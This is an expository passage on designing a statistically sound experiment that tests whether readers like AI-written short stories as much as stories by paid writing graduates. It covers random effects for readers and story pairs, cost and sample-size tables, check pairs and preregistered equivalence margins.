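Researchers often overlook differences between the items being compared. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 people compared 50 pairs of titles and chose the AI title 61.8% of the time. The statistical model allowed for differences between raters but not between titles. A lead that large would probably survive an analysis that allowed for both, but a lead of 4 points might not. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* recommends a model that treats both participants and items as random samples (crossed random effects).

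Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the emphasis on large numbers of items. He argues that five to ten well-chosen items are often enough for an experiment about why something happens, and that researchers should look at the result for each item instead of only the average. A study of whether rhyme makes readers prefer AI poems might need only a few carefully matched pairs. Testing a claim that AI stories equal human stories does require many stories, because the claim is about the average over works that nobody has tested.

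His advice about averages applies to both kinds of study. He reanalysed an experiment in which people chose partners from photographs. On average, an expansive pose made almost no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% against 22%), and the original paper concluded that poses had no influence. But the pose made a significant difference for about half of the individual partners, in one case of more than 30 percentage points. These effects ran in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. In the same way, AI stories can have a 50% win rate overall because they win on some briefs and lose on others.

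### A protocol for short stories

Suppose researchers want to test whether regular readers of short fiction like stories by a particular AI model as much as stories that graduates of writing programmes are paid to write. They choose a margin of 45% to 55% and stories of 3,000 words.

They first have to decide how many stories to commission. At the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid ($75 for up to 450 words), a story costs $500. Reading a pair takes 24 minutes, or half an hour with the questions, which costs $10 if readers earn $20 an hour. If each reader judges five pairs, with the spreads assumed above for pairs and readers, the variance of the win rate is about

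0.04 / pairs + 0.26 / judgements

and it must not exceed 0.00023. Several combinations achieve this.

| Pairs | Judgements | Human stories | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | Over 100,000 | $87,500 | Over $1,000,000 | Over $1,000,000 |
| 200 | 8,400 | $100,000 | $84,000 | $184,000 |
| 250 | 3,750 | $125,000 | $37,500 | $162,500 |
| 400 | 2,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |

The cheapest of these designs has 250 pairs with 15 readings each. Commissioning costs more than three times as much as reading, which may be another reason researchers use short excerpts.

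The researchers recruit 250 graduates, who each write one story to a different brief. The model gets the same 250 briefs, and the researchers use its first complete story for each, unedited. They report the model's name and version. To make a claim about AI in general, they need stories from several models, just as they need many writers.

The researchers recruit 750 people who already read short fiction and give each one five randomly chosen pairs of stories, in random order and without authors' names. Random assignment on this scale is practical. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* collected 293 very short stories and gave each evaluator six of them.

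The researchers also recruit 75 editors and published writers to judge ten pairs each, so three experts read each of the 250 pairs. If these experts agree with one another as strongly as Chakrabarty's did, 250 pairs are too few to test the narrow margin but just enough to test a margin of 40% to 60%. The researchers therefore register the wider margin for the experts.

After reading the first story, and before seeing the second, general readers say whether they would have finished it if nobody were paying them, and experts say whether they would publish it in their next issue. After the second story, readers say which one they prefer and whether they prefer it slightly or much, or say they have no preference. Those with no preference then say which they would pick if they had to. The equivalence test uses everyone's final pick, so ties don't shrink the sample or change the meaning of the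 margin. The researchers report the ties and the strength of preference separately.

Answers to the first question can support a different claim, that the AI stories are good enough. The researchers might require the whole interval for the share of readers who would finish an AI story to lie above 60%, a figure they also fix in advance. The answers are less reliable for picking out individual good stories. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, gives a formula for how many ratings each work needs for a reasonably reliable score. Five are enough if two raters' scores correlate at 0.39, as they did for creativity in human drawings. If the correlation for stories is only 0.16, each story needs 16 ratings.

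Every general reader judges one extra pair as a check on the test. Half of them compare a story that a magazine published with one that it quickly rejected. If the published story doesn't win clearly, the panel is not sensitive enough. The other half compare two stories by the same model or by two graduates, as a substitute for a placebo pair. Anand similarly included pairs of samples from one AI system, whose true difference was zero. If readers state strong preferences as often in these pairs as in the AI-human pairs, their preferences in the AI-human pairs reflect differences between individual stories rather than between AI and human authors.

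Before anyone reads a story, the researchers publish the equivalence margins, the exclusion rules, the method for handling ties, and an analysis plan that accounts for variation among both readers and story pairs.

| Part | Cost | What it adds to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 250 human stories by 250 writers | $125,000 | The result applies to graduates in general, writing for a fee |
| 250 AI stories | Very little | The result applies to this model, used in this way |
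| 750 general readers | $37,500 | Equality within 45–55% for people who read short fiction |
| 75 experts at $50 an hour | $18,750 | Equality within 40–60% by professional taste |
| "Would you finish it?" and "Would you publish it?" | Included in the reading time | Whether the stories are good enough, as well as equal |
| Check pairs | $7,500 | A draw is not the result of careless reading |
| Published plan | A few days' work | Nobody fitted the margin to the result |

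The total is about $189,000, before staff costs and fees for the magazine stories. If the general readers choose the AI story 49% of the time, the interval runs from 46.5% to 51.5%, and the researchers can claim equality. If they choose it 54% of the time, the interval reaches 56.5%, and the researchers can't claim equality even though the AI stories did better. They could then claim non-inferiority if their plan included it. An ASTM standard on backing up advertising claims also treats "superior", "equivalent" and "unsurpassed" as separate claims.

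Researchers with less money can widen the margin. For general readers alone, a test with a margin of 40% to 60% needs only 100 pairs and 500 judgements, and costs about $55,000. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of chatbots, fixes the budget first and cuts the size of the test to fit it. A preference test can do the same if the margin widens as the sample shrinks, so that a $55,000 test is never used to support a claim that needs a $162,500 test.
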